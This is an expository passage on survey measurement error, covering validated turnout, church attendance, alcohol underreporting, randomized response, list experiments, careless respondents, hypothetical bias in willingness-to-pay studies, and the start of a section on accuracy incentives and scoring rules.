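In *Validation*, Ansolabehere and Hersh (2012) compared one of these national files with the answers of 26,181 people in an online survey about the 2008 presidential election. In the survey, 84.3% said they had voted, but the file had a record of voting for 68.5%. Turnout among all eligible Americans was 61.6%, so the survey overstated it by about 23 points. About 16 of those points came from people who claimed a vote that the file did not show, and the other 7 came from voters making up a larger share of the sample than of eligible Americans. Almost everyone with a recorded vote reported it. Of those without one, 52% said they had voted, about twice the share that the National Election Studies had found in the 1980s.

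Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, since 98% of the interviews took place within two weeks of the election. Respondents were also accurate on questions where a false answer would flatter them less. About 94% of people whom the file listed as black or white, or as Democrats or Republicans, described themselves the same way. But 64% of people with no registration on file said they were registered. Ansolabehere and Hersh conclude that the false claims reflect social desirability bias among people who like to think of themselves as voters.

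Educated, well-off and strongly partisan nonvoters were the most likely to claim they had voted, so relying on people's answers exaggerates the difference between voters and nonvoters. Voters were 22 percentage points more likely than nonvoters to have a bachelor's degree according to the answers, but only 10 points more likely according to the records. The answers also suggested that men had voted at a higher rate than women, when the opposite was true.

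Berent, Krosnick and Lupia (2011), in *The Quality of Government Records and Over-estimation of Registration and Turnout*, give a different explanation for the gap between reported and recorded turnout. They tried to match respondents in another 2008 survey to the records of several states, and found the records full of errors. People move, change their names or register as "J. Robert Smith" in one place and "John Smith" in another. When a researcher can't find a voter's record, she counts that voter as a nonvoter. People who vote are also more likely to take surveys, so the high turnout respondents report may be accurate for them.

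Their example shows how the two problems can combine. Official turnout is 60%, but 80% of respondents say they voted, and a researcher finds voting records for 65% of respondents. Suppose all 1,000 respondents told the truth. The researcher has failed to find the records of 150 real voters, but her figure of 65% is close to the official one, so the check appears to have worked. Of the 350 people she counts as nonvoters, 150, or 43%, appear to have lied.

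Failed matches between respondents and voting records would also produce some of the patterns that Ansolabehere and Hersh cite against this explanation. Nearly all the errors would run in one direction, because a failed match can make a voter look like a nonvoter but rarely makes a nonvoter look like a voter. The apparent liars would be educated and interested in politics, because they would be real voters. The accurate answers about race and party don't settle the question either, since researchers could check them only for people whose records they had found.

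Nonvoters whose records did turn up provide better evidence. In *Validating Self-Reported Turnout by Linking Public Opinion Surveys with Administrative Records*, Enamorado and Imai (2020) matched two surveys about the 2016 election to a file of more than 180 million voters, using names, ages and addresses to estimate the probability that two entries belonged to the same person. Of the people they found on the file without a recorded vote, 30% to 40% said they had voted. Clerical errors may explain some of these cases. When Ansolabehere and Hersh tested their own commercial file against Florida's records of an earlier election, it was missing about 6% of the votes. An error rate of that size could explain only part of the apparent misreporting.

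An experiment by Hanmer, Banks and White also points to deliberate misreporting. After the 2010 elections, they asked people whether they had voted, first telling some of them that researchers could check the answer in public records. Those who were told this were less likely to claim falsely that they had voted. The warning couldn't have restored missing records or improved anyone's memory, so some people must have known that the answer they would otherwise have given was untrue.

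The first two rows of the table come from Ansolabehere and Hersh's validation study, and the last two come from Enamorado and Imai's.

| Survey | Said they voted | Vote on file | Official turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Election Study, 1988 | 69.5% | 60.1% | 52.8% |
| Cooperative Congressional Election Study, 2008 | 84.3% | 68.5% | 61.6% |
| American National Election Study, 2016 | 76.0% | 59.8% | 58.8% |
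| Cooperative Congressional Election Study, 2016 | 83.8% | 55.7% | 58.8% |

The last row supports Berent and colleagues. People who volunteer for a political survey are unlikely to vote less than everyone else, yet the file recorded lower turnout among them than in the whole electorate. More than one in ten respondents had given no address, so the software must have missed some voters.

Estimates of how much each source contributes to the gap vary. Enamorado and Imai cite an analysis of the 2012 election by Simon Jackman and Bradley Spahn, who attributed six points of the gap to false claims, four to nonvoters' reluctance to take surveys, and three to people voting because they had been interviewed about the election. Pew Research Center cites Jackman and Spahn's estimate that commercial files omit at least 11% of adults. When Pew validated its own panel's turnout in 2024, it searched three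 commercial files but still counted anyone it could not find in any of them as a nonvoter, whatever that person had said. A figure such as 52% is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how many nonvoters misreport. Surveys overstate turnout in other countries too. *The Accuracy and Value of Voter Validation in National Surveys* cites an average gap of 13 points across 130 studies in 43 countries.

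Because ballots are secret, researchers cannot use official records to check which candidate someone chose. They have to compare the person's claim with something else, such as what the person said just after the election. The Argument's *The Trump voters telling pollsters they never voted for him* reports that 18% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters who now approve of Donald Trump wrongly recalled voting for him, compared with 0.4% of her voters who disapprove of him. Some of them may have misremembered because they inferred their past vote from their present opinion.

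### Church attendance and alcohol

There is no register of who goes to church, so the economist Devin Pope used location data from more than 2 million Americans' phones to estimate attendance in *Religious Worship Attendance in America* (2024). He counted a visit when a phone entered the grounds of one of about 480,000 places of worship, as he explains in Chicago Booth's *Fewer People Are Church Regulars Than Claim to Be*. In 2019, 73% of people attended at least once on their religion's main day of worship. Only 5% attended weekly, compared with about 22% who say in surveys that they do.

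The 5% figure is sensitive to missing phone data, because a regular worshipper who often leaves her phone at home drops out of the weekly group. If her phone is absent from one service in four, she will appear to have gone 39 times in the year even if she never missed a Sunday. The demographer Lyman Stone criticised the phone data, and Pope (2024) defended them in *Response from Devin Pope, on religious attendance*.

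Pope's estimate of total attendance, about 45 million Americans in a typical week, is less sensitive to this problem. If 22% of some 250 million adults really went every week, they would make up 55 million, not counting children or people who go occasionally. To explain that gap, the phone data would have to be missing about a fifth of all visits, and many more to leave room for the occasional worshippers.

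An older study with different weaknesses reached a similar conclusion. In the 1990s, researchers used churches' attendance figures and counted cars in parking lots. According to Religion News Service's *How many Mormons are actually in church every week in the US* (2024), they found that about half of the Christians who called themselves weekly attenders probably weren't. These people were not necessarily all lying. Someone who has always belonged to a church may take "How often do you attend?" as a question about what kind of person she is, and report her usual habit without subtracting the weeks when she was ill, travelling or overslept.

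Social desirability bias should lead people to under-report their drinking, and survey respondents do report drinking far less alcohol than shops and bars sell. Governments tax alcohol, so they have good records of sales. Boniface and Shelton (2013), in *How is alcohol consumption affected if we account for under-reporting?*, found that the drinking reported in English surveys came to about 60% of the amount sold. In the United States, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *US State Alcohol Sales Compared to Survey Data*, found that the drinking reported in a large telephone survey accounted for only about 22% to 32% of sales.

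Sales records can't show who left out the missing drinks. Some alcohol goes down the sink, some goes to tourists, and some goes to people in hostels or hospitals whom surveys don't reach. Heavy drinkers may also be harder to interview. If all respondents reported 60% of what they drank, a group that drank twice as much as another would still report twice as much. But the survey would undercount people who drank more than a given limit. A man who drank 20 units a week would report 12, and would appear to be within the British guideline of 14.

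Nelson and colleagues did find that states with higher alcohol sales tended to have higher reported drinking. The survey was therefore useful for comparing states, even though it was a poor measure of how much Americans drink.

### When survey answers matched real votes

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities decided citizenship applications by secret ballot. Voters received a leaflet that described each applicant's age, sex, education, country of origin and degree of integration. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) gave survey respondents similar descriptions of imaginary applicants and varied the details at random, so that they could measure how much each detail, such as country of origin, changed the chance of approval. Their paper, *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, compares these effects with those in the real votes.

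Hainmueller and colleagues tried several survey formats. The best was the paired conjoint, which shows two applicants side by side in a table of attributes. Its estimates were within 2 percentage points of the real effects on average, so a survey could have shown which applicants Swiss voters would turn away. The match is more impressive because the researchers ran the survey years after the votes.

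The study compared only the effects of attributes, which could match even if respondents wanted to seem generous and approved everyone a little too readily. The real decision was also unusually similar to a survey question, since citizens read a short description, marked a ballot in private, and had to give up almost nothing. Other behaviour is less like answering a survey. In *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, Möller and Petzold describe the results of comparing survey experiments with real behaviour as highly varied, and propose that the match depends on social norms and on how much people must give up to act.

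### Hiding the answer behind a die

Most embarrassing acts and opinions leave no record to check answers against, but a researcher can try to remove the motive for misreporting. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue that embarrassment changes an answer only when the respondent has in mind someone whose opinion matters to her, believes that this person could learn her answer, thinks she knows which answer they want, and expects some bad consequence if she gives another. A promise of confidentiality requires her to trust the researcher, while other techniques make it impossible for anyone, including the researcher, to work out her answer.

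In the forced-response technique, the respondent rolls a die where only she can see it. If it shows 1 she says yes, if it shows 6 she says no, and on any other number she answers truthfully. A yes from her could be an admission or just a roll of 1. The researcher knows how often each number comes up, so she can work out the total:

share saying yes = 1/6 + (4/6) × true share

If 30% of people say yes, about 16.7 percentage points come from people who rolled a 1. The remaining 13.3 points come from the two-thirds who answered truthfully, so the true share is 13.3 ÷ 0.667, or 20%. Only 56% of the people who said yes have the embarrassing trait, so a yes doesn't prove that someone has it.

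The die also adds noise. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about 4.3 points, compared with 2.5 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. The researcher would need about three times as many respondents to match the direct question's precision.

A more serious problem is that the method works only if people follow the die. Someone who has never taken a bribe may refuse to say that she has, even when she rolls a 1. If every innocent person refused, the share saying yes in the example would fall from 30% to 16.7%, and the formula would give a true share of zero. In *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (2018), Leslie John and her colleagues reported nine experiments in which such methods often produced lower estimates than direct questions, and sometimes negative ones. Their respondents worried that others would take an innocent yes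 for a confession.

### Counting items on a list

A list experiment lets people answer a sensitive question without rolling a die or saying yes. One random group reads a list of, say, four harmless statements and reports only how many are true of them. Another group reads the same list with the sensitive statement added. If the average count is 2.15 in the first group and 2.35 in the second, the difference is 0.20, so the sensitive statement is true of about 20% of people. A count of five would reveal that the sensitive statement is true of the respondent, so researchers choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

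This protection costs even more precision than the die. Suppose that each group has 500 people and that the counts have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the difference is

√(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.063

The margin of error is about 12 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 8% to 32%. Reducing the margin to 4 points would require about 4,800 people in each group. With the original 1,000 people, the list experiment would typically have a larger error than a direct question unless embarrassment shifted the direct answers by more than about 6 points.

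Embarrassment often has only a small effect on survey answers. Blair, Coppock and Moor compared 30 years of list experiments, published and unpublished, with direct questions on the same subjects. The results typically differed by less than 10 percentage points, and on some subjects the difference was close to zero. This is good news for ordinary surveys, but a small difference across a whole sample can still mean that many of the people with something to hide are denying it. If 20% of people have taken a bribe and 10% admit it, the bias is only 10 points, but half the bribe-takers have denied it.

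The comparison also depends on the list experiments being accurate, and tests of their accuracy have had mixed results. In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) asked people in Mississippi how they had voted in a referendum on abortion. Direct questions greatly understated the vote against the measure. A list experiment came closer to the official result, and a method that used a randomising device came closer still.

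In *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, Kuhn and Vivyan (2022) ran list experiments on turnout in two countries and had records of whether each respondent had voted. The direct question had less error overall, even though some people answered it by falsely claiming to have voted. Counting statements is harder than answering a question, and people made many mistakes in the list experiments. The standard checks on list experiments did not reveal these mistakes.

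Careless counting can also make a sensitive statement seem true of some people when it is true of no one. People who pick a number at random average 2 when the options run from 0 to 4, and 2.5 when the sensitive statement extends them to 5. If 10% of people do this and the statement is true of no one, the two groups' averages will still differ by 0.05, and the researcher will report that it is true of 5% of the public. In *Alien Abduction and Voter Impersonation in the 2012 U.S. General Election* (2014), John Ahlquist and his colleagues used one list experiment to estimate how many Americans had voted under someone else's name and another to estimate how many had been abducted by extraterrestrials. The two estimates were nearly the same. Researchers have also used list experiments to measure belief in false claims that favour people's own party, and carelessness can inflate those results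 too.

### Careless answers and jokes

A researcher can look for careless respondents by asking about something that can't be true. Mercer, Kennedy and Keeter (2024) of the Pew Research Center did this in *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*. Anyone can join an opt-in panel, usually for small rewards, and some members click through surveys as fast as they can. Pew asked members whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share is roughly zero, but 12% of those who gave their age as under 30 said yes, as did 24% of those who described themselves as Hispanic.

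In an opt-in poll from December 2023, a fifth of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew responded by putting the same statement to a panel it recruits by sampling home addresses at random, and 3% of people under 30 agreed. The two surveys differed in more than their recruitment, but the submarine question makes careless or dishonest answers a far better explanation of the opt-in result than a large, hidden group of young Holocaust deniers.

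The arithmetic of such cases is simple. Let b be the share of attentive people who hold a belief, c the share of all respondents who are careless, and y the chance that a careless person says yes. The survey will show

(1 − c) × b + c × y

If no one holds a belief but 6% of respondents tick yes or no at random, the survey will show 3% support, which a newspaper could report as about 8 million American adults. If the careless respondents always tick yes, perhaps because they think it will qualify them for more paid surveys, the figure is 6%. The same carelessness barely changes the measured support for a common opinion. When 60% of attentive people support a policy and 6% of respondents answer at random, the survey shows 59.4%.

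Careless respondents can also make unrelated beliefs look correlated. Suppose that 5% of respondents say yes to everything, and that 2% of the rest hold each of two unrelated strange beliefs. About 6.9% of the sample will say yes to the first belief, and 73% of those people will also say yes to the second, compared with 2% among attentive respondents. A researcher could easily conclude, mistakenly, that some people are drawn to strange ideas in general.

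Some false answers are jokes. In a large American study, adolescents filled in a questionnaire at school, and interviewers later visited many of them at home. Fan and colleagues (2006), in *An Exploratory Study about Inaccuracy and Invalidity in Adolescent Self-Report Surveys*, reported that only two of the 253 students who claimed at school to have an artificial limb turned out to have one. Joke answers distort research on small groups most, because a few dozen jokers can outnumber a group's real members. If the jokers also invent drug use and arrests, the group's rates of both will look falsely high.

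A single impossible question will miss half of the people who answer at random, because they will happen to say no. Three will catch seven in eight. An invented claim about politics is a weaker test than an impossible claim about oneself, because an attentive person can find it plausible, as many people did with the fictitious Public Affairs Act. Even so, most Americans in a study of election misinformation did not claim to have seen or believed falsehoods that the researchers had made up, according to Northwestern University's *New Study on Election Misinformation by CCPP Director Erik Nisbet*. Impossible questions also work only on people who aren't reading, and offer much less protection against software that fills in surveys and can recognise a trick question.

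## Hypothetical payments compared with real ones

Official records can show whether someone voted, but not what a household in Ohio would give up to keep oil off an Alaskan beach its members will never see. Economists who need such a figure usually ask people for it. In contingent valuation, a researcher describes a good that has no market, such as a clean coastline, and asks people what they would pay for it. People may say they would pay more than they actually would, and researchers can test this when they can sell a good as well as ask about it.

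### A price for an oil spill

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Fishermen could document their losses. The State of Alaska also wanted to measure the loss to people who cared about the coast but would never visit it, so it hired a team led by the economist Richard Carson.

Interviewers told about 1,000 Americans what damage the spill had done, then described a programme of escort ships that would prevent a second such spill over the next ten years. They asked each person whether they would vote for the programme if it cost their household a single tax payment of $10, $30, $60 or $120, chosen at random. About 67% said they would vote for it at $10, 52% at $30, 50% at $60 and 34% at $120.

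Turning these votes into a value takes an assumption. A cautious method, the Turnbull estimator, is among several that Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, compare. It assumes that people who would pay $10 but not $30 value the programme at exactly $10, and so on up the scale. The average is then at least

10 × (0.67 − 0.52) + 30 × (0.52 − 0.50) + 60 × (0.50 − 0.34) + 120 × 0.34 = 52.5

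About $41 of the $52.50 average comes from people who said yes to $120, and no one knows whether their limit was $121 or $1,000. This is a common problem. In 120 data sets that Whitehead and colleagues assembled, an average of 23% of people said yes to the highest price. Carson's team therefore used the median, about $31 per household. Across 91 million households, that came to $2.8 billion, while the average would have given $4.8 billion. Exxon settled with the state and federal governments in 1991 for about $1 billion, so no court had to rule on the survey.

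The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which had to write rules for future claims, asked a panel of experts whether the method was sound. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow led the panel, and its members included Howard Schuman, who had repeated the forbid/allow experiment. In 1993 the panel concluded that such surveys could give a court a reliable enough starting point if researchers followed strict rules. It said researchers should interview people in person, remind them of their budgets and of other things they could buy, and ask them to vote yes or no at a stated price. The agency later proposed halving survey values unless a researcher could justify a different correction.

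### One group says, another pays

The standard test divides a sample at random. One group says what it would pay for something, the other group has to pay, and the difference is hypothetical bias. Researchers need a way to get the second group to reveal what the good is worth to them, since shoppers who expect to haggle will start low. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, describe a lottery that does this. A woman names the most she would pay for a mug, and the researcher draws a price at random. If the draw is no higher than her figure, she must buy the mug at the drawn price. Otherwise she can't buy it. She does best by naming what the mug is worth to her. If it is worth $20 and she names $27, a draw of $24 makes her overpay by $4. If she names $15 and the draw is $17, she can't buy the mug, even though the price is $3 less than it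 is worth to her.

Suppose the group answering hypothetically names $27 on average and the group that has to pay names $20. The ratio is 1.35, which is also the median in a well-known review of such tests, *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005). Murphy, Allen and colleagues found 59 studies that reported both stated and real values, and kept the 28 in which both groups had valued the good in money and by the same method, which gave 83 comparisons. Economists at the time commonly believed that people overstate values by a factor of two or three.

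The same 83 ratios ranged from 0.76 to 25.08. Their mean was 2.60, which seems to support the common belief, but it would have been 2.33 without the largest ratio. Averaging ratios also exaggerates bias even when no study is extreme. If people overstate a value fourfold in one study and understate it fourfold in another, the errors cancel out, but the ratios of 4 and 0.25 average 2.1. A researcher who divided the stated $27 by 2.60 would predict a real payment of $10.38, about half of what people paid in the example. Halving the stated value, as the agency proposed, would give $13.50.

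The ratio of the two averages doesn't show how the overstatement is spread across respondents. The average would be $27 if everyone named a figure 35% too high, but also if 93 people in 100 truthfully said $20 and the other seven said $120. Dividing every answer by 1.35 would correct the average in both cases, but in the second it would make 93 accurate answers wrong.

Later reviews cover many more studies and put the typical bias in much the same range. In *Understanding hypothetical bias*, Penn and Hu (2018) analysed 131 studies, in which stated values averaged almost twice the real ones. Schmidt and Bijmolt looked only at consumer products and services. They estimated an average overstatement of 21% from 77 studies and 115 effect sizes, using a method that is less sensitive to a few very large ratios. Kanya et al. (2019) calculated a pooled ratio of 1.79. In *Factors Explaining Hypothetical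 Bias*, Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020) analysed 462 comparisons from 87 studies, with a mean ratio of 2.11 and a median of 1.41. About a tenth of the ratios were close to 4 or higher, so the median is not enough to judge how far to trust a particular survey.

The reviewers agree much less about what makes the bias larger. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named a figure. But Schmidt and Bijmolt found about 10 percentage points more bias when researchers inferred values from choices between products than when they asked directly. Several reviewers reported more bias for public goods, such as cleaner air, than for private ones, and one team reported the opposite. In Atozou and colleagues' data, the medians were almost identical, at 1.39 for public goods and 1.41 for private ones.

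Schmidt and Bijmolt do agree with Murphy and colleagues that the bias is greater for more valuable goods. Murphy and colleagues' simplest model predicts a ratio of stated to real value of 1.84 when people say they would pay $7.18, and 2.59 when they say $26.55. Part of that pattern may be an artefact. Because the stated value is the numerator of the ratio, studies in which people happened to exaggerate most will have both high stated values and high ratios.

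Studies also differ in how real their "real" payments are. In *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021) grouped tests by what they compared hypothetical choices with. Most (39) used experimental choices that had some real consequence. Only seven used choices people make in ordinary life, without a researcher's influence. Hypothetical answers can also understate what people would pay. In transport research, survey answers often imply a lower value for an hour of travel time than people's actual journeys do, so a planner who relied on the survey could underestimate how many drivers would pay a toll.

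### Why people name too much

The simplest explanation is that people who say yes don't have to pay. A person with $50 to spend this week can't buy a $300 coat, but she can say that she would. This would explain why people overstate more for expensive goods, since they can usually afford a bar of chocolate.

Other people may be trying to please the interviewer or look generous, the same social desirability bias that affects reports of voting. In *Information Videos Mitigate Hypothetical Bias in Discrete Choice Experiments*, Lin, Nayga and colleagues (2025) asked Chinese students to choose between packets of beef jerky, some with a low-carbon label and some made from plants. The students overstated what they would pay for the carbon label more than for the plant-based product. Lower emissions benefit everyone, so paying for the carbon label looks virtuous. The label was also unfamiliar, and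 Lin and colleagues name lack of experience as another possible cause.

In *Incentive and Informational Properties of Preference Questions* (2007), Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argued instead that some people exaggerate because they expect their answers to matter. Suppose a woman wants a new nature reserve and thinks a successful survey will lead to a fundraising appeal. She has reason to say she would donate, because her answer makes the appeal more likely and commits her to nothing. When the appeal comes, she can leave the giving to others and still enjoy the reserve. Her answer then overstates what the reserve is worth to her. Her donation understates it, so a researcher who treats the donation as the true value will overestimate hypothetical bias.

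A compulsory tax removes both temptations. If the reserve goes ahead only when enough people vote for it, and everyone then pays $20, she should vote yes only if the reserve is worth $20 to her. This argument assumes that she cares about the result and believes her vote could affect it. Carson and Groves call a question that meets these conditions consequential. If she thinks that no one will act on the survey, their theory makes no prediction about her answer, because she expects the same outcome whatever she says.

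Finally, many people do not know what a good is worth to them. Uncertainty alone should produce guesses that are too low as often as too high, so explaining overstatement requires something more, such as a habit of saying yes when in doubt. The evidence still suggests that familiarity with a good reduces overstatement. Murphy and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment in which people's stated values for pints of strawberries were consistent with what others paid, while in a series of studies from the same period hunters overstated the value of permits. Schmidt and Bijmolt found greater bias for specialty goods, which people buy rarely and after much thought, than for other products. Those goods also tend to be expensive, so the pattern fits the first explanation almost as well.

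### Warnings, doubts and consequences

These explanations suggest different remedies. Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor introduced the most popular one in *Unbiased Value Estimates for Environmental Goods* (1999). Before asking the question, they told respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay, discussed why, and asked them to answer as if the money were real. Economists call such a warning "cheap talk".

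In *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, Penn and Hu (2019) combined 67 studies and found that warnings lowered stated values by about 20% on average. That would bring the $27 in the example down to $21.60, close to the real $20. They also found that warnings had a larger effect where the actual bias was larger, which is reassuring because a 20% cut would make unbiased answers less accurate. But a lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate. Someone who has just read that people name amounts that are too high may name a lower one, whatever she thinks the good is worth.

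The warnings that researchers call cheap talk also vary a great deal. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025), in *Mitigating Hypothetical Bias in Choice Experiments*, read the warnings in 172 articles and found that only 10% included all three parts of the original. Of twelve articles that had tested whether a warning worked, three reported success and four had mixed results. Lin and colleagues found that how a warning was delivered mattered too. They gave four groups the same warning and product information, as text or as video, and compared each group with students who had to buy what they chose. Most values were closer to the real ones in the groups that watched a video, but all four groups showed some bias.

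A second remedy is to ask people who say yes how sure they are, and to count only the surest as buyers. Blomquist, Blumenschein and Johannesson (2009), in *Eliciting Willingness to Pay without Bias using Follow-up Certainty Statements*, compared two versions, in which people either say whether they are "probably" or "definitely" sure or rate their certainty from 1 to 10. Both versions had removed the bias in earlier tests.

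The cut-off is hard to choose. Suppose 27 people in 100 say they would buy a print, and 20 in a comparable 100 actually buy it. If 20 of the 27 rate their certainty at 8 or more, counting the other seven as refusals makes the survey match the sales. But the researcher could choose 8 only because she already knew the sales figure. If 23 people had answered 7 or more and 14 had answered 9 or more, then without that figure she would have had no more reason to report 20 than 23 or 14. Recoding also only turns yeses into noes, so it lowers the estimate even when the original answers were accurate. Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, concluded that the method works better than warnings but can overcorrect, and called for more tests against binding payments.

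Researchers can address the problem more directly by giving answers real consequences. Lin and colleagues told the students in their real group that one of their 16 choices, drawn at random, would become a purchase. Each choice therefore mattered, although most were never carried out. Public goods such as a coastline can't be sold this way, so researchers who study them tell respondents, truthfully, that officials will see the results. Christian Vossler, Maurice Doyon and Daniel Rondeau compared surveys with financially binding choices in *Truth in Consequentiality* (2012). They found that people could reveal their values truthfully if they thought their answers had more than a weak chance of influencing policy. People who believe this may also differ from sceptics in other ways, such as how much they trust the government or care about the good being valued, so the belief may not fully explain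 why their answers are truthful.

Overall, the remedies seem to help. In Atozou and colleagues' data, the median ratio was 1.08 in comparisons that used a remedy and 1.58 in those that did not. These were different studies of different goods, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the remedies, but Haghani and colleagues think the evidence is strong enough to recommend including at least one in every hypothetical choice experiment.

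### Hausman against Carson

Jerry Hausman, an economist at MIT (not the philosopher Hausman who objects to defining preferences as choices), has opposed contingent valuation since the *Exxon Valdez* case, when he edited a volume of critical studies that Exxon had paid for. In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012), he argued that twenty years of attempts had not solved its problems. Carson defended the method in the same journal issue, in *Contingent Valuation: A Practical Alternative When Prices Aren't Available*.

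Hypothetical bias was one of Hausman's objections. Another was that people demand far more to accept a loss than they say they would pay to prevent it, so the size of a damage claim depends on which question the researcher asks. Defenders reply that the same gap appears when people trade real mugs for real money. If so, the gap comes from people's preferences and appears in both surveys and markets, but a court still has to decide which of the two figures an oil company owes.

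The most damaging objection is that people's answers hardly depend on how much of the good they would get. In a study for Exxon's volume, William Desvousges and his colleagues asked shoppers what they would pay to save migrating birds from dying in waste-oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people were valuing the birds, a hundredfold increase in the number saved should have raised the average by more than $8. Hausman concludes that they were expressing approval of a good cause, or making up an answer on the spot. Such an answer would be a constructed preference at best, and multiplying the average by 91 million households would not measure the damage.

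Carson blames the questionnaire, which the shoppers filled in themselves at a mall. It described the three numbers of birds as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the population, so someone who paid attention to the percentages would have seen three small losses. Carson also points out that in most studies designed to test whether people offer more money for a larger amount of a good, they do.

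Hausman replies that offering more money for a larger benefit is too easy a standard, and that the answers should add up. If people would pay $30 to clean one lake and, with that lake clean, $20 to clean a second, they should pay about $50 to clean both. Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train tested this in *An Adding-Up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality* (2015) and found that the parts came to about three times the value of the whole. After BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a large team that included Carson gave some households a longer list of the damage than others. In *Putting a Value on Injuries to Natural Assets* (Bishop and colleagues, 2017), they reported that households would pay $153 to prevent the longer list of damage and $136 to prevent the shorter one. The $17 difference shows that the answers responded to the amount of damage, but no one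 knows how large the difference should have been.

Carson and Hausman also disagree about the alternative to using these surveys. Carson warns that when no one estimates what people would pay to protect a place they never visit, officials tend to count its value as zero. Hausman would rather have no estimate than a bad one, and would leave such decisions to experts and elected officials.

Carson is more convincing about goods that people know and use. A typical overstatement of 35% to 40% is no larger than many other uncertainties in a cost-benefit analysis, and researchers can reduce it. In 1996 he and his colleagues compared survey values with values inferred from behaviour, such as how far people travel to a lake, and found that the survey values were slightly lower on average. Hausman is more convincing about the kind of value that the *Exxon Valdez* survey was designed to measure. Tests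 of hypothetical bias rely on goods that a researcher can sell or a vote can provide, so they don't show how much people overstate what they would pay to protect a distant coast from a spill. The failures to add up are more relevant evidence on that question.

### Biased levels and biased effects

Many researchers care less about how much people would pay than about what changes that amount. A company may want to know whether a sustainability label makes customers willing to pay more for coffee. If everyone exaggerates by the same amount with and without the label, the survey overstates what customers would pay but still measures the label's effect correctly.

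Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, stresses that the reverse can also happen. Several recent studies have found no clear difference between the average answers of paid and unpaid participants, and some researchers have taken this as a reason to stop paying. The last row of the table, which uses invented figures, shows why that is risky.

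| | Without label | With label | Effect of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real payments | $20.00 | $23.00 | $3.00 |
| Stated payments, everyone adds $7 | $27.00 | $30.00 | $3.00 |
| Stated payments, everyone adds 35% | $27.00 | $31.05 | $4.05 |
| Stated payments, no bias on average | $17.00 | $26.00 | $9.00 |

In the last row stated payments average $21.50 across the two versions, exactly as real payments do, but the label appears to be worth three times as much as it is. To detect this, a researcher has to vary both the label and the stakes, which creates four random groups. She can then estimate

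payment = α + β₁ × label + β₂ × hypothetical + β₃ × (label × hypothetical) + error

where "label" is 1 for people who see the label and 0 for the others, and "hypothetical" is 1 for people who don't have to pay. The true effect of the label is β₁, and the bias in the measured effect is β₃. If half of the participants see the label, the average bias in the level is β₂ + β₃/2. In the last row β₂ is −3 and β₃ is 6, so the average bias is zero. An experiment that varies only the stakes can't reveal β₃.

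Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that had varied both whether payment was real and one other condition. In the first, people divided five euros between themselves and a stranger, and the money started in either the giver's envelope or the stranger's. People gave away about nine percentage points more when the money was imaginary. Using imaginary money also shifted the estimated effect of the starting envelope, by a larger amount and in the opposite direction, though this estimate was very imprecise. In the second, shoppers were 18 points more likely to choose a yogurt when they didn't have to pay for it. Removing payment shifted the estimated effect of showing the yogurts in virtual reality by less than a third as much, and the true shift could have been zero. The third experiment paid people for factual accuracy. Without payment, their estimates were about six points higher on a scale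 of 0 to 100, but an irrelevant number they had just seen influenced them about as much as it did with payment.

The imprecision is hard to avoid because β₃ is a difference between two differences. With 1,000 people and a standard deviation of $15, a simple comparison of two equal groups has a standard error of about $0.95. Dividing the same people into four groups to estimate β₃ doubles the standard error to $1.90, for a margin of error of about $3.70. The experiment could miss a bias as large as the label's whole $3 effect, and the researcher would need 4,000 people to estimate β₃ as precisely as she could estimate the effect of the stakes alone with 1,000. Fitzgerald therefore recommends keeping the stakes real, if necessary by telling participants that only some of their choices, drawn at random, will count.

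## Paying people for accurate or truthful answers

In 1988, near the end of Ronald Reagan's eight years as president, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that unemployment and inflation had risen since 1980, although both had fallen. In 2000, after eight years under Bill Clinton, Republicans gave the more negative answers. Larry Bartels described this pattern in *Beyond the Running Tally* (2002) and concluded that party loyalty changes how people perceive the economy. But survey respondents face no penalty for a wrong answer, and some may have known the truth but answered wrongly to criticize the other party's president. Researchers can test this by offering an accuracy incentive, a payment that depends on how close an answer is to the truth, and seeing whether the answers change.

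### The price of exaggerating

The payment has to make honesty the best policy, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 70% chance that unemployment rose last year. One well-known formula, the quadratic scoring rule, gives her

score = 1 − (outcome − report)²

where the outcome is 1 if unemployment rose and 0 if it didn't, and the report is the probability she states. If she reports 70%, she scores 0.91 if unemployment rose and 0.51 if it didn't, so she expects 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. If she claims to be certain, she scores either 1 or 0 and expects 0.70. In general, someone who believes p and reports r gives up (p − r)² on average, so she does best by reporting exactly what she believes.

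A simpler formula, 1 − |outcome − report|, deducts the size of the error. It would give her 0.58 on average for answering honestly and 0.70 for claiming certainty, so she would earn more by exaggerating.

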